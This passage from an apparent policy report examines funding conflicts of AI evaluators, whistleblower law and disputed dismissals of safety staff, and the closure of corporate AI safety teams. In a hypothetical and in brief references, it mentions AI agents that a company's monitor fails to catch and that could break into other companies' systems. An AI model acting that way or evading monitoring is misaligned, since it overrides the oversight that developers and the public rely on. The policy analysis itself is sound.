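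The partnership has advantages, because Accenture can hire far more people than METR and knows how large organisations use AI. The commercial ties may do little harm if the aim is to find faults that Anthropic wants to fix, but they matter much more if Anthropic cites Accenture's work as evidence that a model is safe. Accenture could help by keeping Faculty's staff and bonuses separate from the Claude business, and by publishing how it does so.

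### Philanthropy pays: METR, Transluce and Epoch AI

METR has never accepted funding from AI companies. Its donors include the Audacious Project (a funding programme run from the conference organisation TED), several foundations and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. METR's *Why donate?* also rules out donations by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction.

METR used to be less strict. In an earlier appeal for donations, its head, Barnes, wrote that METR would accept money from AI company employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as they supplied less than half of its funding. Transluce still allows such donations. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI employees supplied 38% of Transluce's revenue, which is under METR's old limit but would break its current rule.

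The stricter rule is better for an evaluator that works inside those companies. Donors who are employees and hold shares may not intend to influence anyone, but the evaluator would know that they could lose a great deal of money if it published a damaging report. Transluce makes disclosures and bans funders from exercising editorial control, but neither measure prevents self-censorship.

METR's rule has gaps too. It does not obviously cover money that an employee gives to a pooled fund whose managers later choose to support METR. It also has no provision for former executives, and one of METR's donors is Schmidt Sciences, which the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt co-founded. Gifts from such people may be harmless, but "no company money" does not mean that no donor has an interest in the industry.

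Companies can also give evaluators free use of their AI models. METR receives what it calls "significant free tokens" and uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Barnes listed this free access among the reasons METR was not immune from conflicting incentives. An evaluator needs to use the model it is testing, and making it pay would only send donors' money to the company. Free tokens for general engineering are closer to an ordinary subsidy. METR could publish what its free tokens would have cost so readers can compare that sum with its donations.

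### Depending on a few donors

An evaluator that refuses industry money may end up relying on a few wealthy donors. A single grant can be large. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that researches trends in AI, lists in *Funders* a grant of $22.7 million from the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving in October 2026, on top of $3.3 million earlier in the year. It publishes every donation of $70,000 or more, so anyone can see how important this funder is.

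A donor can shape what the public learns without interfering with any report. It can pay for research on catastrophic risk but not on biased appointment software, or the reverse. Each published finding might be accurate while nobody investigates the other subject. The donor may also lose interest, so an organisation that has hired dozens of people with one grant will think hard before criticising a cause the donor cares about.

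METR says it relies on a wide range of independent donors, and its list is fairly varied. The list includes the UK AI Security Institute, and a small part of METR's income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. But a long list can mislead if a few donors supply most of the money, or if several take advice from the same people. Readers would learn more from the largest donor's share of revenue than from the number of donors.

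Evaluators also have a practical reason to take big grants. Barnes said METR's recruiting depended partly on fundraising because AI companies were offering such high pay. An organisation that accepted only small donations might be very independent but have no staff who could understand a frontier model.

Campaigning watchdogs have the same problem with less money. One response is the European AI & Society Fund, which pools money from several foundations and makes grants to civil society groups that work on AI in Europe. Pooling gives each foundation less influence over a group, and the group may survive if one foundation withdraws. But a group that gets nearly all its income from the fund still depends on one committee. Multi-year grants with staggered end dates would help, because a donor could not stop all the money at once.

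### Companies, governments or insurers pay

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million a year at the spending levels Koivula and Tlaie used. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and take advice from industry and civil society.

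The companies can afford these sums. Anthropic expects to invest at least four times as much per year in the Accenture partnership as the largest contribution in this proposal. A pool would stop one company from rewarding a lenient assessor with more work, but all the companies might still prefer a lenient fund, and assessors will know if companies can withdraw when they dislike the fund's choices. Contributions would therefore need to be compulsory, or at least fixed for several years, and companies should not have a majority on the body that chooses the assessors.

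The Gujarat study only partly supports such a pool. The researchers raised the money for their pool, so they did not test whether companies try to control a fund they pay into.

Governments can pay for scrutiny from taxes or a levy on the companies. A public body can also assign the assessor and, if the law allows, order a company to act on the findings. But a government that buys a company's models, or wants the company to build data centres, may not welcome a bad report about it. The next government may also cut the budget. Public money works best when the assessor has a fixed term and can publish without a minister's approval.

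Insurers have a more direct interest in accuracy because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. Koivula and Tlaie give an example from Germany. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It grew into the TÜV inspection system, which now covers cars and medical devices. An AI insurer could charge companies less if they pass a credible assessment.

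This could work for the clinic software company, whose insurer can estimate what a few lawsuits from patients would cost. It is less promising for catastrophic risks. Insurers learned about boilers from many separate accidents, but a disaster caused by a frontier model might be the first of its kind and affect every policyholder at once. An insurer also cares only about harm it would have to pay for, so a dangerous model could be cheap to insure if no law makes its developer liable.

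### Safeguards a reader can check

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard to check. A useful statement gives the largest funder's share of revenue, the value of free computing and model access, and any other business between the assessor and the company. It should appear in the report itself, since few readers will search for a separate policy. METR promises to do this for conflicts it cannot remove. Disclosure leaves the conflict in place, however, and Abdalla and Abdalla think it is better to cut the financial ties, or at least severely limit them.

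A ban on equity should cover individual evaluators as well as their organisation. But evaluators often come from AI companies, and Koivula and Tlaie note that former employees may be unable to sell their shares for some time. A total ban would exclude some of the best-qualified people. The organisation could instead keep them off any assessment of their former employer until they have sold. The same rule should apply to shares in a rival, because an OpenAI shareholder could profit from a harsh report on Anthropic.

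Cooling-off periods limit the influence of past and future jobs on evaluators' judgement. An engineer should not assess last year's employer, and an evaluator should not join a company straight after giving it a favourable report. A year or two seems reasonable, but evaluation organisations may need to pay people during the gap to get anyone to accept the condition. Outsiders can partly check compliance from public career histories.

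Rotating auditors gives only limited protection against misreporting. Gujarat already limited auditors to three years at a plant, but they still misreported because they had to please their next client.

The safeguard AI most clearly lacks is having someone other than the company choose the auditor. Anthropic chose METR and Accenture, and OpenAI chose its four assessors. Illinois could do better in 2028 by keeping a list of qualified auditors, removing those with conflicts, and assigning one from the rest at a fixed fee. A second auditor could then repeat a random sample of the tests. Companies could also act without waiting for the law. Anthropic, for example, could put its evaluation money into an account it does not control and ask a public body such as the UK AI Security Institute to choose who receives it.

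## Protecting people and organisations that object

Independent funding does not help an engineer who loses her job for raising a concern, or a small watchdog that has to answer a subpoena. Yet most checkers rely on such people, and evaluators and regulators often learn where to look from an employee. One ethics worker told Ali and colleagues that he left his job to avoid becoming an unprotected whistleblower. Having left, he can no longer give evaluators or regulators new inside information.

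### Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell at Google

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team together. In 2020 they and several co-authors, including the linguist Emily Bender, wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on the risks of very large language models. They argued that such models use a lot of energy, absorb prejudices from poorly documented web text, and write so fluently that readers credit them with understanding. Google already used a language model in its search engine.

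That November a Google manager told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it. She asked who had objected and how they had reached their decision, and wrote that she would agree on a date to leave if Google did not meet her conditions. She also sent an angry email about her treatment to an internal group for women. In early December Google replied that it accepted her resignation, and that she would leave immediately because parts of that email were inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. Gebru says she did not resign and that Google fired her.

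Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, said the authors had submitted the paper for internal review a day before the deadline instead of two weeks, and had ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Those would be ordinary reasons to ask for revisions but weak reasons to forbid publication. Some colleagues replied that internal reviewers normally checked for confidential information, not for research the paper had left out. An academic conference accepted the paper.

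Google locked Mitchell's account in January 2021 and dismissed her on 19 February, saying she had moved confidential business documents and other employees' private data out of the company. According to press reports, she had used a script to search her messages for evidence that Google had discriminated against Gebru. Both accounts may be accurate, since somebody who suspects discrimination needs evidence, and the messages she copies may also concern people not involved in the dispute.

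Google attributed each departure to something other than the criticism, and outsiders could not tell whether it would have acted for that reason alone. The same difficulty comes up in almost every later case.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or disclose that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign, putting nearly $2 million at risk, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*.

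Sam Altman apologised, saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity and that he had not known about the provision allowing it to do so. Vox then published company documents with his signature that allowed it. Within days OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises. Even if the company never carried out the threat, it could have kept people quiet for years without outsiders knowing why.

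In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained about broad confidentiality agreements and asked for an anonymous way to reach boards, regulators and independent experts. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, kept his equity because journalists embarrassed the company. As Sayidali and colleagues point out, the law offered him little protection.

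### OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. In its first statement, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, OpenAI said an investigation had confirmed that the three mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures", but did not name the organisation.

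Two of the three, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team. Each gave a different account of the dismissal, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Korbak said OpenAI told him in a meeting, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She said the company had given her access to the email for recruiting, and its IT staff never acted on her request to remove that access.

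Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI models' behaviour can still be monitored. Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that, according to the researchers, he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

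On 8 October, the safety researchers OpenAI had fired published a four-page letter to the company's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. They denied misconduct and denied telling The Information, a technology news site, about problems with monitoring the Astra model. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) quotes their worry that the company's messages about the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". OpenAI replied the next day, calling their conduct a "significant breach of trust" and denying that it had fired them for raising concerns. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics and did not connect the dismissals with METR or Hugging Face.

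Nobody outside OpenAI can settle who is right. A company often has legal reasons not to discuss former employees in public, and the three have an obvious interest in describing themselves as dissenters. But those reasons would not have stopped OpenAI from telling Korbak in writing which rule he had broken. Whether or not he broke one, a colleague who talks to METR every week needs to know what they may say, and will probably say less if they can't find out.

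The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending or narrowing its work with METR. Six weeks later, OpenAI named METR one of its four embedded assessors, with an assignment limited to one large training run.

OpenAI had earlier dismissed two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks in 2024, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said his "leak" was a document about future safety measures, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing what he thought was sensitive. He had also sent the board a memo criticising the company's security. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his dismissal.

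In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to its planned adult mode, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her firing was unrelated to her objections. These cases show how hard it is for an employee to prove retaliation when the company can give another reason for firing her. They don't prove a policy of retaliation, since safety staff handle sensitive material and some will break rules.

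### Subpoenas and visa bans

A company can put legal pressure on critics it does not employ. In 2025, while fighting a lawsuit by Elon Musk to stop its restructuring, OpenAI sent subpoenas (legally enforceable demands for documents) to several nonprofits that had criticised the restructuring. These nonprofits included Encode, which had filed a brief on Musk's side, and The Midas Project. A sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to Nathan Calvin, Encode's lawyer, at his home one evening. Calvin said it asked for his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees about California's SB 53. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project said OpenAI wanted to know about everyone the group had discussed the restructuring with, including journalists and congressional offices.

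Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to find out whether Musk was funding or coordinating its critics, and that such requests are normal in litigation. That was a fair question, particularly to ask a group that had taken Musk's side in court, but OpenAI could have answered most of it with a list of donors and any correspondence with Musk. Messages to legislators about a safety bill had much less to do with the restructuring. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, said publicly that the subpoenas did not look good.

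The Midas Project has since twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, so the subpoena did not silence it. But a group with a handful of staff can lose weeks to a demand that takes a large company's lawyer a few hours. People who confided in the group may also wonder who will read their messages. A watchdog can prepare by storing sources' names separately from its other files, and foundations that fund watchdogs could set aside money for lawyers.

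Governments can put pressure on critics too. In December 2025 the US State Department barred five Europeans from the country. One was Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, and the others led groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation: Germany's HateAid, Britain's Global Disinformation Index and the Center for Countering Digital Hate. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, accused them of pressing American platforms to suppress American opinions. The dispute was about social media, not AI, but many of the same groups investigate both. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate and is a permanent US resident, sued, and a judge temporarily stopped the government from detaining him. Four weeks later his organisation published its estimate of how many sexualised images Grok had made.

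A European watchdog that needs to meet American researchers or testify to Congress now has to consider this risk. It could ask American partners to publish or present its findings, but that would not help a director whose family lives in New York.

### Where an employee can take a concern

Suppose a researcher at a frontier developer in California finds that the company's monitoring software misses some of what its AI agents do. She thinks the agents could break into other companies' systems, but her superiors want to keep training. Her protection depends on whom she tells and which of three legal texts applies.

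California's SB 53 and the EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 already protect whistleblowers, and the directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* is still only a bill, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with five colleagues from both parties. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late August, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to improve the proposals before passing any of them.

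| Whom she tells | SB 53 | EU directive | US bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Protected | Protected, if the company's procedure allows it | Protected |
| Internal hotline | Protected; large developers must accept anonymous reports | Protected; employers with 50 or more workers must have a channel | Protected, if the recipient can investigate or act |
| Board | Directors receive reports quarterly | Depends on the company's procedure | Unclear for outside directors |
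| Regulator | State attorney general or a federal authority | National authorities and EU bodies | Federal regulators, law enforcement and Congress |
| Evaluator | No specific protection | No specific protection | No specific protection |
| Press | No specific protection | Protected under certain conditions | No specific protection |

Her manager is usually the best person to tell first, because he may know something she doesn't and can fix the software fastest. It also helps to put the concern in writing, so that she can later prove when she raised it. SB 53 would protect her because her job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, but it would not give the same protection to a colleague in sales who noticed the problem. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) attributes this kind of gap to late amendments that reduced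 the number of people covered. An older law protects other Californian employees when they report lawbreaking, but not when they report danger.

If the manager does nothing, she can use the hotline. SB 53 requires the largest developers to tell an anonymous reporter every month what they are doing about her concern. The EU directive gives a company up to three months to give a substantive response, which may be too slow, because OpenAI took less than four weeks from announcing that Astra might be critically dangerous to judging its safeguards good enough for release. Anonymity may not protect her much, since perhaps three people in the company have seen the results she is reporting.

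Reporting to the board makes sense when the chief executive is part of the problem. But the US bill protects reports to a supervisor or to another person "working for the employer" who can act on them, and an outside director may not count as working for the employer. It is even less clear whether the bill covers reports to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, whose members sit on the board of the company's nonprofit parent. A company can remove the doubt without legislation by giving every employee a written right to contact such a committee directly.

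Whistleblower laws protect an employee who reports to a regulator more consistently than one who reports to anyone else outside the company. A regulator can also demand documents that she should not copy herself. She could also report to the EU's AI Office, which accepts anonymous reports. However, European protection might not help her much if the company dismissed her in San Francisco.

METR might understand an employee's concern better than any regulator, but none of the three texts specifically protects an employee who reports it to METR. So the US bill might not have helped Korbak even if it had been in force. He could have claimed protection for anything he told his supervisors, but the bill does not list conversations with METR among the disclosures it protects.

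Going to the press is a whistleblower's last option because she can't control what happens to the information afterwards. The EU whistleblower directive protects her if she first reported through official channels and nobody took appropriate action in time. It also protects her if she goes public straight away because she has good reason to believe there is an imminent danger to the public, or that the authorities would retaliate or fail to act. American employees often resign first. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could become too powerful for humans to control. According to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026), the speaker of the New York City Council then asked him to testify as the council considered new AI rules. Someone who resigns can no longer be fired, but may still hold company shares and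 be bound by a confidentiality agreement.

### Conduct that is dangerous but legal

Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report that somebody broke the law, and our researcher may not be able to name a law that bad monitoring software breaks. Sayidali and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether current law would have protected someone who foresaw the Hugging Face attack and warned the government. They name New York as the exception among the states.

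SB 53 protects some reports of legal conduct, but only where the danger comes from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. An AI agent that breaks into another company's servers may be alarming but fall far short of that threshold, so a researcher who reported it would have to argue that the next such incident could reach it.

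The US bill would set a lower bar. It would protect someone who reasonably believes that her employer has failed to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. It would also cover security lapses that could let someone steal a state-of-the-art system. The legal research group LawAI considers the protection for reports of danger the bill's most important feature. Congress has written whistleblower laws for other specific industries, such as nuclear energy in 1978, according to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*.

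Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but want Congress to delete the words about an appropriate response. They expect employers to argue that any response, however feeble, leaves the employee without protection. If the developer in the example adds one more alert to its software, the employee might have to prove both that the danger was real and that the alert was not enough. It should help that her belief has to be reasonable, not correct, but she would still have to decide whether to speak before any court had explained what "appropriately" means.

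The gap is probably smaller in Europe for frontier models, because the AI Act requires their developers to assess and reduce systemic risks. An employee who reports that a company is ignoring a serious danger will therefore often be reporting a breach of the Act too.

The clinic software company is a harder case. SB 53 does not apply because the company is not a frontier developer. An engineer whose manager told him not to measure waiting times may have found unfair treatment of poor patients, but that may not be illegal, and a long wait is hardly a substantial danger to public health. The US bill covers employers of any size, but it excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors, and the company could argue that its appointment software is one. For harms like this, his best protection is a company policy that promises no retaliation, which a court may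 or may not enforce.

### Other gaps in the American bill

Evaluators' staff have the weakest position. Someone at METR or Apollo Research may notice that a developer has reported only its better test results, but they don't work for that developer. Gitau and colleagues read the bill as leaving such people out, and would extend it to anyone who has access to a non-public system under a written agreement. To show the effect of narrow wording, they cite the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron scandal. The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower complaints under the act, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary of the listed company. Congress later had to amend the law.

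The compensation the bill offers is another weakness. An employee who wins would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. If she earns $300,000 a year and spends a year out of work, the doubled pay comes to $600,000. But she may also have lost $2 million in unvested shares, and courts have not settled whether an employer must compensate her for them. A foreign employee could also lose her right to stay in the country. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to mention both equity and visas. They would also let the government fine a company up to 1% of its worldwide revenue, because damages for one researcher are trivial to a frontier developer.

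The bill deals fairly well with dismissals that have more than one cause. An employee would need to show only that her report contributed to the dismissal. The company would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. Gitau and colleagues would go further and presume retaliation whenever the company acts against an employee within 90 days of her report, unless it can prove otherwise. That would help someone dismissed a few weeks after objecting to a launch, but it could also tempt an employee who expects to be fired for poor work to file a concern first. The company could defeat her claim with a record of earlier complaints about that work.

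Under the bill, no contract could take these rights away or force the employee into private arbitration. An agreement like OpenAI's old one therefore could not cancel her protection, but the bill does not expressly forbid companies from writing such an agreement, and many people would obey it without asking a lawyer whether it was valid. American securities regulators already prohibit companies from impeding reports to them, and Gitau and colleagues want the same prohibition here.

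### Telling a disclosure from a leak

Companies have good reasons to keep some information confidential. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, and a precise account of how monitoring fails could show an attacker, or a later model trained on the text, how to evade it. Internal files contain users' conversations and details of colleagues' private lives. Disclosing research methods could help rivals move faster, which was Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's assessment.

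Confidentiality also makes internal criticism easier. Engineers write frank memos about a model's faults because they expect only colleagues to read them. If these memos might reach a newspaper, engineers will write fewer of them, and embedded evaluators will have less to read. A developer that lets evaluators such as METR into its offices needs some control over what they disclose, or it will not let anyone in again. An employee who sees one alarming test result may also misinterpret it.

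These reasons justify limiting what information employees can disclose and to whom, but not a ban on criticism or a rule so vague that employees learn its limits only when they lose their jobs. A better rule would treat a disclosure as legitimate if the employee reasonably believes it reveals a serious danger, a breach of the law or a broken safety commitment, and if she shares only what the recipient needs to act on it. She should need stronger reasons to tell a wider audience. For example, she could tell a regulator or an evaluator bound by confidentiality about a faulty monitor as soon as she had grounds for concern. Before telling a journalist, she would need to have tried those routes or have good reason to think they would fail or take too long. Even then, she could say that the monitor misses dangerous behaviour without explaining how to get past it.

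Under this rule, Korbak's conversations with METR would have a presumption in their favour, because OpenAI had asked METR to investigate and had made him METR's contact. OpenAI could rebut the presumption by showing that he passed on something METR had no use for, or something OpenAI had plainly told him to withhold. Copying thousands of files to a personal account would usually fail the test, even for a good cause. An employee who needs files as evidence should be able to ask the company to preserve them, and the company should face a penalty if it deletes any.

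Someone other than the accused manager needs to apply the rule. Before dismissing a safety employee for mishandling information, a company could be required to tell her in writing what she shared, with whom, and which rule that broke. She could then ask an independent lawyer or a board committee to review the decision. The security team could suspend her access during the review, but she would stay on full pay. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee could review these decisions. It would see the confidential details that the company can't publish, and could tell the remaining staff whether the three researchers had broken a clear rule.

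## Disbanded and reorganised teams: how to read the record

A company can also get rid of internal critics by closing their team, without accusing anyone of misconduct. Between September 2022 and February 2026, Meta, Twitter, Microsoft and OpenAI closed seven teams that worked on the ethics, safety or social effects of their technology. In five of the seven cases, most of the staff moved to other jobs at the same company, so a reader can't tell from news of a closure how much of the work stopped.

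### Microsoft's Ethics and Society team

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team helped designers apply the company's AI principles to products. The Office of Responsible AI wrote the principles, but a former employee quoted in Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* said product staff often could not see how they applied. The team wrote rules where there were none and invented a role-playing game, Judgment Call, in which designers imagined how a product might do harm. In 2020 it had about 30 members, including engineers, designers and philosophers.

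In October 2022 Microsoft cut the team to about seven people. John Montgomery, the vice-president in charge, told its members that the chief executive and chief technology officer were putting "very very high" pressure on staff to get OpenAI's newest models to customers. One employee asked him to reconsider, and he refused. He said the team was "evolving", not going away, and that product teams would take on more of its work. Most of those who left the team got other jobs at Microsoft. On 6 March 2023 Montgomery told the remaining members on a video call that Microsoft was eliminating the team, as part of 10,000 job cuts across the company.

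The team had spent part of 2022 examining Bing Image Creator, which used an OpenAI model to turn written prompts into pictures. The team found that a prompt with just an artist's name and a medium, such as painting, produced images almost impossible to tell from the artist's own work. In a memo, the researchers proposed blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace where people who searched for an artist could buy that artist's work. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before it launched the tool in several test countries. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns. Both accounts could be true if Microsoft made other changes.

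The memo warned of "brand damage" and bad publicity, the kind of argument that Ahlawat and colleagues found most likely to persuade a product team. By the employees' account, it still failed. If Microsoft did ignore the advice, it did so while the team still existed, so keeping the team would not have been enough unless the team also had some power to make product managers respond.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

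OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems smarter than all humans combined. Ilya Sutskever, one of the company's founders, led it with the researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

Six people familiar with the team's work said it never got that computing power (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). The team received far less in its ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and executives routinely refused the team's requests for more. One source said nobody told the team how OpenAI would calculate the 20%. The promise might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for the first three years and most of the rest in the fourth.

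The team closed after about ten months. If OpenAI had spread the 20% evenly over 48 months, it would have owed the team only about 4% by then. If it had planned to deliver most of it in the fourth year, it would have owed 2% at most. The team never got close to 20%, but that doesn't prove OpenAI had already broken its promise. The refused requests are better evidence that the work had low priority. Kahn's sources were anonymous, partly because OpenAI's exit agreements threatened their equity, and the company did not respond to his questions.

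Leike made a similar complaint under his own name. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes his statement of 17 May 2024, in which he said he had resigned after a long disagreement with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities. "Safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products," he wrote, adding that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Sutskever had announced his departure a few days earlier.

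OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and promised rigorous testing and "a very tight feedback loop". Kahn interpreted this as a shift towards testing models already in development and away from theoretical work on controlling much more powerful ones. If so, a Superalignment researcher could have kept her job at OpenAI even though the company had stopped pursuing the research it hired her to do.

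Five of the sources said the shortage of computing power got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman, which Sutskever had supported. Another said the shortage had existed from the start. Either way, the team apparently relied on Sutskever's standing to win arguments about its budget. The next alignment lead, John Schulman, another founder, did not stay long either; Obsolete reported that he left for Anthropic that August.

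### OpenAI's Preparedness team

The Preparedness team assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, shortly after the attack on Hugging Face became public. On 18 August OpenAI told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

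OpenAI does not dispute that it has divided the work among senior staff, so the disagreement is mostly about whether they still count as a team. Brockman described the aim as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI hired from Anthropic in February to run Preparedness, now works only on the implications of AI that improves itself. If the team still exists, it has no leader unless Jain has taken over that job too.

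The Next Web argued that a named team used to be responsible for deciding whether a model had become critically dangerous. That exaggerates the team's authority, since Altman or someone he designated made the final decision. But the team did bring together the evidence on different catastrophic risks, and someone has to be responsible for noticing when those risks combine. For example, the cybersecurity lead might find that a model can break into a laboratory's ordering system, while the biology lead finds that it can plan an experiment but not obtain the materials. Each might rate the model below the danger threshold, although the two abilities together could be much more dangerous.

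OpenAI could still hold back a model after the change, since it announced its slowdown of Astra a week into August. But nobody outside the company knows whether former Preparedness staff supplied the evidence for that decision.

The coverage also shows how one disputed report can come to look like an established fact. The OECD's AI incident monitor, CTech and The Next Web all relied on the Financial Times, so their reports are not independent confirmation of the closure. The OECD monitor's AI-generated entry of 16 August, *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), recorded the closure without qualification. CTech mistakenly called the departing head of revenue the chief financial officer. The Next Web published OpenAI's denial above its original article and admitted that it should have asked the company for comment first.

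### The other closures

Meta created its Responsible Innovation team in 2018 to find possible harms in new products. The team had about two dozen members when Meta closed it in September 2022 (Taylor, 2022, *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products*). Most members were to get other roles, but Meta did not guarantee everyone a job. The team had advised against letting Facebook Dating users filter people by race, PC Gamer reported. Meta said it preferred separate teams for specific issues (GamesIndustry.biz, *Meta disbands Responsible Innovation team*). It was also trying to save money after its first fall in revenue as a listed company.

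The most abrupt closure was at Twitter. In November 2022, a week after Elon Musk bought the company, it dismissed all but one member of its machine-learning ethics team, according to a former member quoted by Gizmodo (2022). The team had found evidence of racial bias in the software that cropped users' photos, and Twitter had stopped using the software. Twitter did not immediately answer when Gizmodo asked whether work on AI accountability would continue.

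Meta's Responsible AI team had been shrinking before Meta broke it up. Benzinga's *Meta's Bold AI Push Comes At Significant Cost*, a partly AI-written summary of reporting by Insider, gives its size as 30 in 2020, later nearly 40 and then about 25. An insider described the team's new focus as making sure that "we don't break any laws or get sued again". Meta's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response*, written for the summit at the start of November, said the company continued to invest in the team. On 18 November Meta confirmed that it was dispersing the team. Reuters' *Meta moves members of its Responsible AI team* (2023) reported that most members would move to generative AI and some to AI infrastructure, to bring them closer to the products.

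In October 2024, Miles Brundage announced that he was leaving OpenAI and that the company would disband his AGI Readiness team. The team had advised on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for AI as capable as humans. Quartz reported that the team's economic researchers would move to the chief economist and everyone else to other teams. Some of the team's projects would go to a new Mission Alignment team, according to *Openai Exodus Continues Agi Readiness Advisor Miles Brundage Resigns*.

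By February 2026, OpenAI had also disbanded Mission Alignment and transferred its seven members. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes the team's job as promoting the company's mission, while Ropek's (2026) *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* describes it as work on safe and trustworthy AI. If the first description is more accurate, the closure is weaker evidence of OpenAI's attitude to safety. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist", and by mid-August he had left OpenAI too. Anyone trying to find the old AGI Readiness projects would have to start again after each of these moves, even though each could look like a routine transfer.

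| Team | Closed | Size | Reason or occasion | Where the work or staff went | How well documented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Responsible Innovation | September 2022 | About 24 | Meta preferred issue-specific teams | Most staff to other roles | Well: Meta commented on the original report, which Taylor relays |
| Twitter, machine-learning ethics | November 2022 | No figure | Company-wide job cuts | No known successor | Fairly well: Gizmodo collected former members' posts |
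| Microsoft, Ethics and Society | March 2023 | About 30 in 2020, 7 at the end | Company-wide job cuts | Partly to product teams | Very well: Platformer had a recording, staff accounts and a company statement |
| Meta, Responsible AI | November 2023 | About 25 | To bring staff closer to products | Generative AI and AI infrastructure | Well, from Meta's statement to Reuters; the size is second-hand |
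| OpenAI, Superalignment | May 2024 | About 25 | Both leaders had left | Other teams | Well for the closure; Kahn relies on anonymous sources for the budget |
| OpenAI, AGI Readiness | October 2024 | No figure | Its head left | Chief economist and other teams | Very well: its head announced it |
| OpenAI, Mission Alignment | By February 2026 | 7 | Its leader changed roles | Other teams | Well: Ropek had OpenAI's confirmation |
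| OpenAI, Preparedness | July 2026, disputed | No figure | "Deeper integration" of safety | Subject leads under the head of safety | Closure disputed, new arrangement agreed |

### Has the work stopped or moved?

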